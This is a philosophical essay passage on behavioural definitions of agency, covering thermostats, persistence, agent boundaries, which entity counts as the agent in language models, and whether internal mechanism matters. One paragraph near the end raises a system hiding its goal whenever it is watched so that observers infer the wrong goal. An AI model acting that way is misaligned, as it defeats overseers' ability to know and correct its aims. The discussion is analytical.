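Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in treating the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting". A detailed record of its behaviour might settle the matter. If the goal of McCarthy's thermostat is to keep the room between 19 and 21 degrees, either signal will do for the moment at 20 degrees. The goal model therefore gives each signal a probability of about a half and incurs a log loss of about $\ln 2$ for every such reading, while the switching rule predicts them all correctly. After a hundred of these readings, the odds in favour of a device have grown by a factor of about $2^{100}$.

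The goal model can predict as well as the mechanical one if we add switching as rarely as possible to the thermostat's goal. In a room that responds promptly, the best policy is then to switch the furnace only when the temperature reaches the edge of the band, which is what the thermostat does. But the goal is now about as long as the mechanical rule, so the choice between the models depends on their priors.

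MEG gives the thermostat a high score. Whenever the room reaches 19 or 21 degrees, the thermostat sends the one signal that serves the goal, and it scores the full 0.69 each time. If somebody cuts the wires to the furnace, the score drops to zero because the signals no longer affect the room. The policy hasn't changed, so MEG measures the thermostat in its surroundings and not the policy alone.

If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep calling for "heat" in a freezing room. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat isn't an agent, but they do count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as one, since designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently. The behavioural definition doesn't require an agent to adapt to such a change, and a tenant can use "it keeps the room at about 20" to predict what the radiators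 will do until somebody changes the heater.

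## What makes something one persistent box

The tests of goal models all began with a record of behaviour that somebody had already attributed to one system. If we mixed together the signals of a thermostat and a burglar alarm, we would find no goal that fits, and we would learn nothing about either device. A pattern of acts can show a goal only if the acts belong to the same thing. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, gives this as the reason for identifying lasting entities before looking for goals.

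### Whether persistence is a condition of its own

The word "persistent" might seem redundant in the definition. A thing that exists for one click produces too little behaviour for a goal model to beat a device model, so anything that passes the comparison must have lasted for a while.

That is nearly right, but the comparison also counts objects that nobody believes in. Let "Oddstat" be the thermostat in one house on odd dates and the thermostat in another house on even dates. "It keeps its room at about 20" predicts Oddstat just as well as it predicts either thermostat. But nothing Oddstat does on Monday affects what it reads on Tuesday, whereas a real thermostat that heats a room on Monday night affects the temperature it reads on Tuesday morning.

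In *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) define an autonomous agent as something that senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it will sense later. So persistence adds only a small requirement to being predictable by goals. What a box does and what happens to it must affect it later, either through its own memory or through its surroundings.

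The 1994 definition that separated agents from subroutines by their persistence fits this quite well. In that definition, agents have "their own agendas", so persistence was already linked to having goals. Franklin and Graesser applied the idea to a payroll program, which runs once and then "goes into a coma" until it is called again, and whose output doesn't normally affect its later input. They thought that a spell checker run on a finished document is typically not an agent, while one that watches the typing and corrects it on the fly might be.

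A box doesn't have to run continuously to persist. Suppose two chess programs always choose the same moves, but one stays in memory throughout the game while the other starts afresh for each move, reads the board, answers and quits. Their opponent can't tell them apart, so a behavioural definition has to treat them alike. The second program still persists because each of its moves changes the board it reads next. A subroutine that calculates square roots doesn't persist in this way, since no call affects the next.

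### What an agent can lose

An agent can persist while its matter is replaced. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016) imagine marking every particle of a bacterium in a perfect simulation of all life on Earth, then following those particles. Because the bacterium eats and excretes, the marked particles soon become part of its surroundings, while the bacterium itself consists of particles that were never marked.

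A box can also lose its goals and remain the same box. The numerical test with the triangle allowed for changes of goal, and it would be odd if someone became a different agent by turning back for an umbrella. How often goals change also depends on how we describe them. Franklin and Graesser imagine an agent whose only drive is to do whatever George says. We could say that it gets a new goal every time George speaks, or that it has one goal that never changes.

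Losing a policy is harder than it sounds. A policy covers every possible history, so a child who burns her hand and then avoids the stove hasn't changed her policy. It was true all along that she would avoid the stove after being burned. A policy changes only when something alters the system other than through its inputs, such as a stroke, a software update or an electrician who reverses a thermostat's contacts. The owner may still call it the same thermostat, but anyone who wants to predict it needs a new goal model from that day on. (If we count the electrician's screwdriver as an input, even this becomes a single policy.)

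The boundary can move too, as when somebody picks up a tool or loses a leg. But an agent can't lose every connection with its past at once and remain the same agent. Derek Parfit's account of personal identity makes a similar point. A person at seventy may remember nothing from the age of seven, but overlapping chains of memories, beliefs and intentions connect them to the child they were. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) applies this account to chatbots. An agent without memories can have simpler links to its past, such as the heat left in a room.

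A box can also outlast its agency. Franklin and Graesser mention the sea squirt, which acts during only part of its life. It swims as a larva, then attaches itself to a rock and stays there.

### Boundaries that agents draw for themselves

Before we can say that a box has lasted, we have to say what belongs to it. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, complain that most definitions of agency skip this step. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds the grouping useful. Even a clock, whose parts are fastened together, needs an observer to settle what belongs to it as a clock. They think people usually call robots agents for equally poor reasons, namely that the parts move around together and the designer approves of the result.

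They propose three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system distinguishes itself from its surroundings, without anyone having to do so on its behalf.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of what goes on between it and its environment.
- **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity according to norms of its own, so that it can succeed or fail.

Their model case is a simple cell. Its chemical reactions produce a membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions together, so the cell makes its own boundary. Conditions that keep this process going are good for the cell and others are bad for it, regardless of what an observer prefers. Planets, by contrast, "cannot 'fail' to follow the laws of nature".

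| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell that takes in water passively | yes | no | yes, if this benefits it | no |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

For the second condition, that an agent be an active source, Barandiaran and colleagues require only that a system sometimes adjusts the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. They don't require it to supply the energy, because a gliding bird still seems to be acting when nearly all the energy comes from the wind. (Rosenblueth and his co-authors had classed soaring birds as passive for this reason.) Nor do they require it to have more influence than its environment at each moment. Gravity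 dominates almost the whole descent both for someone who dives off a cliff and for someone who falls off it, but the diver changed the conditions of the interaction by jumping.

A thermostat fails these conditions because a factory built it and a tenant sets its norm. The conditions are also structural. Barandiaran and colleagues say we have to look at how a system is organised inside, and that judging by behaviour alone is much weaker.

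Their main argument against leaving the boundary to observers is a regress like the one about observers of goals, and the same reply works. A boundary can be good whether or not anybody has drawn it. If we draw it at the fox's skin, a short goal model predicts what comes out of the box. If we put the front half of the fox in a box with a bush, no short model predicts the output. The fox makes its own skin, which probably explains why that boundary works so well, but a factory-made boundary can also work for prediction.

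### Does every verdict depend on a frame?

Abel and colleagues start from the same conditions but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They split normativity into having a goal and adapting behaviour to it, which gives four conditions. They argue that checking any of the four first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call a set of such choices a reference frame, by analogy with physics, where a passenger is at rest relative to the train but moving relative to the track.

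1. *Individuality.* There are several sensible places to draw a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of someone holding a stick, which can belong to the person or to the world depending on what they are doing with it. In a learning program, the boundary might take in the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers of the network. Which policy is best for the agent can depend on this choice.
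2. *Source of action.* A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, whereas a bird does seem to be the source of its wingbeats. To establish this, we need a causal model, and as with the mouse on ice, the verdict depends on the variables we put into it.
3. *Having a goal.* Any behaviour fits some trivial goal, so we need a further principle to pick out the meaningful ones, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that are useful in explanations.
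4. *Adapting.* A thermostat that turns the heat on in the cold and off in the warmth changes its output with its input, so it adapts. It also follows one fixed rule for ever, so it doesn't. We have to decide which changes count.

Since an agent must meet all four conditions, they conclude that agency also depends on the frame. They illustrate this with a thermostat in two frames, which could be filled in as follows. One observer draws the boundary around the wall unit and the furnace, counts keeping the room at 20 degrees as a goal, and counts any change of output as adapting, so this observer finds an agent. Another draws the boundary around the wall unit alone, accepts a goal only if it beats the switching rule, and counts only changes to the rule itself as adapting, so this observer does not find an agent.

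Abel and colleagues themselves raise the objection that the first step differs in kind from the others, because moving the boundary changes which system is being discussed. A thermostat and a thermostat with a furnace are two systems, so it is no surprise if one is an agent and the other isn't. Abel and colleagues answer that their case doesn't rest on this step alone, which is fair, but it then depends on the other three.

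A more serious difficulty is that the premises are weaker than the conclusion. The premise about the source of action is only that two plausible choices give different verdicts in some cases, and the premise about adapting is that this happens for many systems. The conclusion is about every system, but perhaps all sensible frames give the verdict that a fox is an agent. One could reply that we would still need a frame to reach that verdict, just as we need one to measure the speed of light, even though every frame in physics gives the same answer. But if all sensible frames give the same verdict, needing one doesn't undermine the claim that the fox is an agent whatever the frame.

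Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", which also seems too strong. They mention that frames might be selected by how useful it is to treat something as an agent. If so, the choices are no more arbitrary than the choice of a map. The comparison with physics is also incomplete, because physicists have exact rules for converting measurements between frames. Abel and colleagues have not yet offered any, and they say that a precise definition of a frame and a proof of their claim are still to come.

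### Finding a lasting thing in a grid of cells

Biehl and colleagues tried to find boundaries using only the laws of a small artificial universe. They wanted a method that could keep track of a living thing even though it exchanges its matter and moves, so that we can't simply watch one region of space. The method also had to allow for what the living thing could have done instead. A bacterium that swam left might have swum right, and would then have occupied different places.

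The third difficulty matters most for a behavioural definition, because a policy covers situations that never arise, so we have to be able to recognise the same system in histories that never happened. A method that assigns a fixed set of grid cells to the agent can't do this. Biehl makes a similar complaint about the standard diagram of an agent, in which one fixed set of variables stands for the agent and another for its environment. Such a diagram can't represent an agent that eats, grows or moves through the grid.

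Their proposal is to treat the whole life of a thing, from beginning to end, as one pattern spread over space and time, and to ask whether its parts make one another more probable. If we cut a pattern into parts, the evidence that the parts belong together is

$$\log \frac{p(\text{whole pattern})}{p(\text{part}_1) \times p(\text{part}_2) \times \cdots}$$

Suppose that a clump of cells appears at one moment with probability 0.01, and a similar clump appears one place further along at the next moment, also with probability 0.01. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together with probability 0.0001, so the ratio of the actual joint probability to this product would be 1 and its logarithm would be zero. If they occur together with probability 0.009, the ratio is 90 and its natural logarithm is 4.5. A pattern is *integrated*, and so a candidate for being one thing, if this logarithm is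 positive for every way of dividing the pattern into parts. Living things should do well on this measure because half a bacterium rarely occurs without the other half, whereas half a rock is just a smaller rock, which is common.

Biehl and colleagues tested the idea in the Game of Life, on a 4 by 4 grid whose edges join up. They looked at three successive moments and divided each pattern into single cells. An empty grid scored 4.9, and the highest-scoring patterns scored 81.9 and 85.4. They then took a history in which something moves and searched for the highest-scoring pattern that covers 14 cells at each moment. That pattern scored 54.4, and its 14 cells changed from one moment to the next. When they moved the starting position down by one cell, the same cells scored only 39.8, but the cells one place further down scored 54.4 again. So the measure can be used to track a thing as it moves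 and to identify it in an alternative history.

These experiments are very small. A 4-by-4 grid has 65,536 possible states and a 6-by-6 grid has about 69 billion, so the calculations soon become impossible. Cutting a pattern into single cells is also only one of the many cuts the definition covers, and Biehl and colleagues called their results inconclusive for anything like a real agent. All the probabilities also depend on a choice of how likely each starting state is, and they treated every state as equally likely.

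Treating an object's whole lifetime as one pattern helps when objects collide. Methods that pick out objects moment by moment have to match each object with its successor, and if two gliders crash and one comes out, these methods don't determine which of the two it is. However, the measure only finds things that last. Biehl notes that soap bubbles count as entities without being agents, and leaves goals for later work.

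### Black holes, ants, companies and people

A black hole is very persistent and has an unusually sharp boundary, which lets things in and almost nothing out. But we would predict its behaviour badly if we modelled it as wanting to swallow everything around it. If a black hole of the same mass replaced the Sun, the Earth would keep orbiting it as before, whereas a creature that wanted to eat the Earth would try to reach it. A black hole, like a planet, can't fail at anything, and the law of gravity predicts both what falls in and what doesn't.

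An ant colony has no skin, and its parts wander off, but if we block the shortest trail to some food, the ants will usually settle on another good one. We can predict this in a few words by saying that the colony is after the food. To predict it from a model of one ant following scent, we would have to simulate thousands of ants. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, describes a similar case, a slime mould that finds the shortest way through a maze and quickly switches to the second-best route when researchers cut the first. The slime mould has no nervous system. Developmental biologists see goals in its behaviour, but cognitive scientists probably would not, since it lacks the kind of memory they study. Hallgren takes these fields to be choosing between predictive models that suit different purposes.

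If the colony is an agent, the ants can be agents as well. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that runs in a computer's file system. It has one layer that moves around the file system, one that compresses files, one that backs them up and one that puts Sumpy to sleep when the computer is busy. They count each layer as an agent and Sumpy as another. The behavioural definition allows boxes inside boxes, so we have to choose a level before we can count the agents in a nest.

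A company can remain one box after everyone in it has been replaced. Suppose nobody who worked for a ferry line in 1990 is still there, but "it charges as much as it can without sailing half empty" predicts the fares as well as it ever did. New staff inherit the contracts, accounts and habits of the old, and the company hires its own replacements, a little as a cell rebuilds its own membrane. Tomczyk (2025), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, points out that the three conditions in *Defining Agency* don't mention being alive. She argues that this approach can show that some groups of people are autonomous agents, and that the usual philosophical approach, which begins with intentions, can't. If the fares become unpredictable when the founder retires, we may conclude that the goals were the founder's all along. If the line splits into two companies that both carry on in the old way, neither has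 a better claim to be the original, but to predict the fares we only need each company to be one box from then on.

People can be harder to model as single agents than companies are. A woman might decide at ten to go to bed early, start another episode at eleven, and at midnight put her alarm clock across the room so that she can't switch it off in her sleep. No single simple goal explains all of this, but one agent with conflicting aims is usually a better model than several short-lived agents. Although moving the clock looks like one agent outwitting another, the woman who wakes up knows where the clock is and why. If we modelled her as two strangers, we would lose that connection and have to explain everything they have in common twice.

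It would be different if she remembered nothing. In the television series *Severance*, some employees have one set of memories at work and another at home, and neither self knows what the other has done. It seems right to describe such an employee as two agents in one body, because what one learns makes no direct difference to the other.

### Which box is the language model?

The philosopher David Chalmers has used *Severance* to think about language models, where the problem is much worse. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, may serve millions of conversations at once, and what happens in one usually has no effect on the others. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) asks which entity we should credit with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", meaning whatever an interpretationist would call beliefs and desires, without claiming that they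 really are. Simple systems can have them, as he says in a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, and a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat does. Chalmers's question is therefore very close to asking what we should treat as the box in the behavioural definition.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives three reasons why Chalmers rejects the model itself, meaning the weights: it is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. The old distinction between agents and subroutines also rules the model out, because other software passes it some text, it returns probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it keeps nothing for the next call.

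The hardware that runs a conversation is also a poor candidate for the persistent box. The philosopher Jonathan Birch points out that data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps of the same conversation. He concludes that the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Chalmers concludes instead that we are talking to a thread, a series of running pieces of hardware, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on many machines around the world but is still one cart that we can put things into.

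The behavioural definition supports Chalmers's view here. Moving between data centres changes the matter running the conversation, but the model in Texas is like the chess program that starts afresh for each move. The transcript brings it up to date, so nobody can tell from its behaviour that it has only just arrived.

It is less clear what happens when a different model takes over halfway. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the conversation then contains two successive minds. Against Birch, they argue that much more than the transcript links one step to the next, because the model keeps reusing its earlier internal results. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions. Some of these carry something like intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation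 of "rabbit" was active before it wrote the first word. The same model on another server rebuilds this state almost exactly from the transcript, but a different model builds its own, so if it takes over after "His hunger", it might finish the line with "habit" instead.

That is a good argument about what goes on inside, but it doesn't settle where one agent ends on a behavioural definition. The plan to write "rabbit" is gone, but the line still rhymes, so "it is trying to complete the couplet" describes the writing before and after the switch. Whether the thread survives a change of language model therefore depends on how much of the goal model still applies. Congdon suggests alternating two companies' models token by token. He hasn't tried it, but he expects that the text would still make sense, and infers that if threads exist at all, each is no longer than a token. But if the text kept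 pursuing one aim, it seems better to conclude that the thread continues through the switches, since the aim would depend little on which model supplies the next word.

**The character.** A user can also tell a friendly assistant to act as a Python interpreter and output nothing but code. The thread continues, but as Congdon says, whatever we were talking to seems to have gone. This makes the character an attractive candidate for the persistent box. Keeling and Street defend it by contrasting a chatbot's character with one in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, where Roberta plays a ruthless queen. We can predict the queen's moves from the queen's desires, but we can do it just as well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her idea of the queen. Roberta's psychology also explains what happens when somebody breaks character, so we don't need to give the queen a mind of her own. They argue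 that a chatbot's character has no equivalent of Roberta, because the underlying model has no coherent psychology apart from the characters it produces. The beliefs and desires are therefore best attributed to the character, which can pass from one model to another, as the role of the Dread Pirate Roberts passes from man to man in *The Princess Bride*.

Characters need some stability to make good persistent boxes, and Beckmann and Butlin report evidence that some have it. Researchers had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. In one of the models, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between roles. The main dimension ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon, and it was similar in all three models.

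Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that the same character in different conversations with the same model is a single mind. On the behavioural definition, this looks like the Oddstat case. One goal model predicts the helpful assistant's behaviour in a conversation in Lima and in another in Leeds, but nothing that happens in the Lima conversation affects the one in Leeds, so these are better described as two agents with the same goals. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) usefully distinguishes recognising an AI's character from re-identifying an individual, much as we can recognise a family's sense of humour in two cousins without mistaking them for one person.

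**The model with its tools and memory.** *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes AI systems that use tools as having two parts, a learned core, which is the language model, and an engineered runtime, which is the software that runs the tools, stores memories, grants permissions, and controls when to retry or stop. The name is an analogy with Descartes's separation of mind and body, though the paper makes no claim about minds. Everything that passes between the two parts must be text or a similar code, and small changes in the runtime's wording can make the same model reliable or erratic.

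The cut between the core and the runtime is an obvious but bad place to put the edge of the agent. A person who loses a notebook still has a memory, but in these systems, as the paper points out, the runtime may hold the memory itself and partly determine what to do next. If we put only the core in the box, the stored memories, search results and orders to stop all become inputs from outside, and nothing in the box has an aim that lasts for weeks. If we include the runtime, the box contains a persistent agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* makes the same distinction between a model that maps prompts to responses and an agent that embeds the model in a continuing loop.

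Even when the box includes the agent's memory, not everything in that memory can affect what the agent does next. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) calls part of an agent's identity active only when it can affect the next step. A privacy rule is active if it is in the prompt or in a document the system has just retrieved, but not if it is only in storage. An agent can therefore store a goal for a month and act on it only on the days when the runtime retrieves it. The behavioural definition can still attribute the goal to the agent, because the agent's policy includes what it would do if the goal were retrieved, but an observer who watches only on the other days will miss it.

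Suppose such a system spends a month moving a firm's accounts to new software, and keeps notes on its progress. If the firm replaces the language model but leaves the notes, the work will probably continue towards the same goal, perhaps with different mistakes. If it keeps the model but deletes the notes, the replies will sound familiar but the project will be lost. We should therefore draw the box around the notes and whatever model is reading them to predict what the system will do to the accounts, though we would do better to look at the character to predict how it will answer a rude email.

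## Internal mechanism as a separate question

Suppose the firm replaced the language model that is moving its accounts with one that worked quite differently inside but would respond identically in every situation. Under the behavioural definition, the firm would still have the same kind of agent with the same goals. Dennett also thought that intentional predictions don't depend on how a system works inside, but it isn't obvious that a definition of agency should ignore internal mechanism too.

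### The argument from prediction

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi gave a short argument for leaving mechanism out. He was writing about goal-directedness, the property of following a goal, and argued roughly as follows:

1. We ask whether an AI system is goal-directed because we want to predict other things about it, mainly whether it is safe and whether it can compete with other systems.
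2. Those things depend only on what the system does.
3. So two systems that behave alike in every possible situation are equally safe and equally competitive.
4. If we called only one of them goal-directed, the label would no longer help us predict what we wanted to know. They must therefore be equally goal-directed, even if one contains a giant look-up table and the other a little man who thinks.

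Shimi used "every possible situation" to mean the whole policy, which nobody could ever observe, so he expected people to need to look inside a system. The source code is often all we have, and we can use it to work out whether the system is goal-directed, but he thought it was a mistake to look there for the definition of goal-directedness.

The second premise needs a small correction, which we can make by counting the time at which an output arrives as part of the output. *Behavior versus structure*, a page by the agent research group Dovetail, uses sorting programs to show how one function can have many algorithms. Quicksort and bubble sort produce the same sorted list from the same input. But for a million items, quicksort typically makes tens of millions of comparisons and bubble sort may make about 500 billion, so they are not equally competitive.

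Commenters found more serious problems. One compared goal-directedness to anger. We want to know whether people are angry partly because it helps us predict whether they are safe to be around. But one of two equally angry people can be safer because he is tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight, and an exhausted angry person may be as safe as a calm one. Anger is still useful for prediction despite these cases. The commenter also thought that a behavioural definition of anger would miss much of it, such as fantasising about punching people, and would miss the difference between being angry and pretending to be.

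Shimi replied that if he only wants to know whether you will punch him, it doesn't matter whether you are angry or pretending, as long as you would act in exactly the same way. He conceded that the argument from safety probably fails, but still wanted to call two systems with the same behaviour equally goal-directed. His reply seems right for someone who only wants to predict punches, but someone who cares how you feel has another use for the word "anger". Shimi accepted this about well-being, but thought that we care about goal-directedness only for its observable effects.

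Another commenter pointed out that we can predict behaviour from something that isn't defined by behaviour. For example, a doctor may expect a patient with an infection to cough, but we don't define infections by coughs. Likewise, goal-directedness might be something inside the system that causes its behaviour.

This objection defeats the argument as Shimi first gave it. But goals still differ from infections. We can identify the bacteria without mentioning the cough, whereas nobody has an equally good account of what inside a fox, a slime mould and a ferry company makes the same kind of goal model work for all three. Leaving mechanism out of the definition is reasonable as long as goal models work this widely and we have no such structural account.

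Shimi later called his earlier ideas confused. His follow-up, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, rejects behaviourism, the view that we should describe behaviour without ascribing any thoughts to the system. It also accepts that structural knowledge is probably the only practical way to check whether a system is goal-directed. It makes the more modest claim that when we worry about goal-directed systems, we worry about a certain range of behaviours, which we need to understand better. Even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that produce those behaviours. Shimi acknowledged that he could be wrong if nobody can describe the range precisely.

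### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of intelligent behaviour produced by a simple mechanism. He was arguing against the view, derived from Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagined programmers writing out every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour and storing the list in a machine. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line.

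Block imagined a machine that would do as well as a person in any hour-long test, though all it does is match strings of letters. He thought that it was no more intelligent than a toaster, and that the intelligence in its answers was the programmers'. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

A defender of the behavioural definition can accept all of this, because it is about intelligence, not agency. Suppose the programmers write the machine's lines as a piano salesman would, so that the conversation comes back to pianos whatever the judge talks about. "It is trying to sell me a piano" predicts the machine's next reply about as well as it would predict a real salesman's. A device model would have to include much of the list to predict as much. On the *comparative* reading, the machine is therefore an agent without being intelligent, just as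 a thermostat is not thought to be intelligent.

The piano machine and the triangle in Heider and Simmel's film both got their goals from the people who made them, but only the machine responds to what happens around it. The machine also differs from a salesman in that its list runs out after an hour, so its policy matches his only until then.

One reply to Block is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn and took 30 turns, the list would need $1000^{30} = 10^{90}$ conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block answered that a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is, which is a fair answer to a proposed definition.

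The commenter who raised the anger analogy thought that such cases shouldn't influence our everyday concepts. That would be like telling a rocket engineer that the concept of length is faulty because an engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light. The commenter also doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems with exactly the same policy unless both systems did basically the same thinking inside. If that is right, behavioural and structural definitions will rarely disagree about two very clever systems with identical policies, but they can still disagree about simple ones. McCarthy's thermostat, for example, could be a look-up table with a row for each combination of temperature and previous signal.

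The other reply concerns where the table comes from. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) considers a system that looks up the best action for every state of its environment. The paper argues that a rule that always finds the best action must already contain a structure that predicts what each action leads to, so the system is in effect modelling the world as it runs. It is plausible that the rule must contain this predictive information, but it doesn't follow that the system does any modelling as it runs, because whoever filled in the table may have made all the predictions beforehand. A printed railway timetable similarly contains the results of planning that was done before it was printed.

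### Definitions that require certain parts

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, proposed a "cognitive" definition in 2020, based on the kinds of thinking we would expect a goal-directed system to do. Ngo thought that Dennett's method works only if we already know which goals a system is likely to have. We do know this for people and chess computers, but perhaps not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. Ngo also thought that we would have to look inside systems that pursue their goals imperfectly. He listed six traits, each of which comes in degrees:

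- **Self-awareness.** The system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- **Planning.** It considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- **Consequentialism.** It chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- **Scale.** Its choices take account of effects that are far away or a long time in the future.
- **Coherence.** Its parts all work towards the plan it has judged best.
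- **Flexibility.** It adapts its plans when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav that sends drivers around traffic jams is consequentialist to a limited extent. Ngo could imagine AI systems that have none of the six traits but can answer questions no human can. He compared them to the human visual system, which does very useful processing but isn't very goal-directed itself.

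We can test some of the properties on Ngo's list through behaviour alone. For flexibility, we could close a road and see whether the system finds another route. For scale, we could offer a reward that arrives next year and see whether the system works towards it. Planning is the clearest example of a property that depends on internal mechanism. Two satnavs might give the same directions in all circumstances even though one compares routes and the other looks them up. Ngo would rate them differently on planning, but the behavioural definition would have to treat them alike.

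In *Agent*, Dovetail gives a list that is closer to a parts list:

- a boundary
- channels for input and output
- a world model
- a representation of values
- a mechanism, such as planning, that uses the model and the values to choose actions

An agent reliably improves the world by its own standards in many different environments. An action that helps in one may do harm in another, so the agent needs some kind of model to find out which environment it is in.

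Dovetail adds that these parts needn't be clearly separate, and that the world model may be mixed up with the planning. This is realistic, but it makes the definition harder to apply. For example, a thermostat has a case, a sensor, a wire to the furnace and a dial that sets the temperature, but it isn't clear whether the metal strip that bends with the heat counts as a world model.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes a condition that every agent must meet, though meeting it isn't enough to be an agent. Writing $I(t)$ for a system's input, $R(t)$ for its output and $\varepsilon(t)$ for random noise, it distinguishes three classes:

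| Class | How input becomes output | |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reacts to the present input, with no memory | $R(t) = \alpha(t)I(t) + \varepsilon(t)$ |
| II | Has a memory, but processes information by a fixed rule $\mathcal{T}$ | $R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t)$ |
| III | Changes the rule itself as a result of its own earlier activity | the rule varies |

Only systems in Class III can be agents, but whether a system is in Class II or Class III depends on where we draw the line between its rule and its memory. A program that learns chess changes the numbers in its neural network after each game. We can count those numbers as part of the rule, in which case the rule changes, or as stored data, in which case the rule is a fixed learning procedure with a large memory. Either way, the program has one policy, like the child who learns to avoid the stove.

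Thermostats are also hard to classify here. The paper lists on/off thermostats as an example of Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or fully off, as an example of Class II. McCarthy's thermostat has to remember its last signal when the room is at 20 degrees, so it can't belong to a class of systems without memory.

### Mechanism as evidence

The best argument for structural definitions is that we only ever see a system in a few situations. *Behavior versus structure* says that agent-like behaviour on some inputs doesn't imply agent-like behaviour on others, whereas agent-like structure does. It also says that a system's structure determines all its possible behaviour, including which inputs would make it do something dangerous.

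Two robots could deliver parcels in the same town for a month and take identical routes, even if one has memorised the routes and the other works them out from a map. If a bridge on their route then closes, the first robot will stop at the barrier and the second will take the ring road. Predicting this difference would require looking inside the robots, because a month of deliveries doesn't reveal it.

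In the comments on Shimi's post, the critic gave a similar example from AlphaGo. We would find it hard to tell by watching whether the full program, which searches through many possible games, was playing or just one of its networks. But knowing which one is playing helps us predict its moves in board positions we haven't seen.

However, the two robots have different policies, because a policy includes what each would do if the bridge were closed. The behavioural definition already distinguishes them. Opening the robots gave us evidence about their policies sooner and with less effort than closing every road in town would have. A comment on *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes the same point about two ways of solving mazes, one by rules of thumb and one by systematic search. If the two solvers did the same thing in all situations, the internal difference wouldn't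 matter. In practice, though, they may do the same thing only in the mazes we have tried.

The same reply works against an argument in the paper about information processing. The argument is that behaviour is inadequate for judging agency because the best poker player may lose through bad luck, and would probably have won with different cards. This is a good reason not to judge players by their winnings, but what a player would do with different cards is part of the player's policy.

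If looking inside a system is the only practical way to find out its policy, the reply leaves us with a behavioural definition of an agent that we can't use to find agents. Deception makes this problem worse. A reader of Shimi's follow-up pointed out that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was physically capable of. If it hides its goal whenever somebody is watching, every record we have will fit the wrong goal model. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act on the goal to achieve it. That is probably true, but it doesn't help much if we need to identify the goal before the system acts on it.

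Internal structure isn't perfect evidence either. The robot with the map will also drive to the closed bridge if its map is out of date and it can't correct the map. If we find a planner in a system, we know the system can plan, but we still have to find out when it uses the planner and how good its information is.

### Does opening the box end agency?

A system can still be an agent under this definition after we learn how it works. The definition treats an agent as a black box, and we can describe a system that way even when we know what is inside. For example, an anatomist who knows exactly how a colleague's stomach works can still predict that she will go to the canteen at one o'clock because she wants lunch.

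Opening the box can still change our minds about whether something is an agent, because we may find a device model that we had missed. A clockwork beetle that runs around on a table and turns away at the edge seems to want to stay on the table. When we turn it over, we find a small sideways wheel under its nose, which touches the table and swings the beetle round when the nose drops. "It turns when its nose drops" is about as short as "it wants to stay on the table" and also predicts that the beetle will turn away from a harmless groove in the middle, so on the comparative reading the beetle isn't an agent.

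The beetle was never an agent, because a better device model was available even before we turned it over. We could have discovered that model from outside by cutting a groove in the table. When we open Block's piano machine, by contrast, we find an enormous list of sentences. The list gives us a device model that predicts everything the machine does, but it is much too long to replace "it is trying to sell me a piano". So the machine is still an agent, and someone who has read the whole list can go on using the goal model.

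### The agent structure problem

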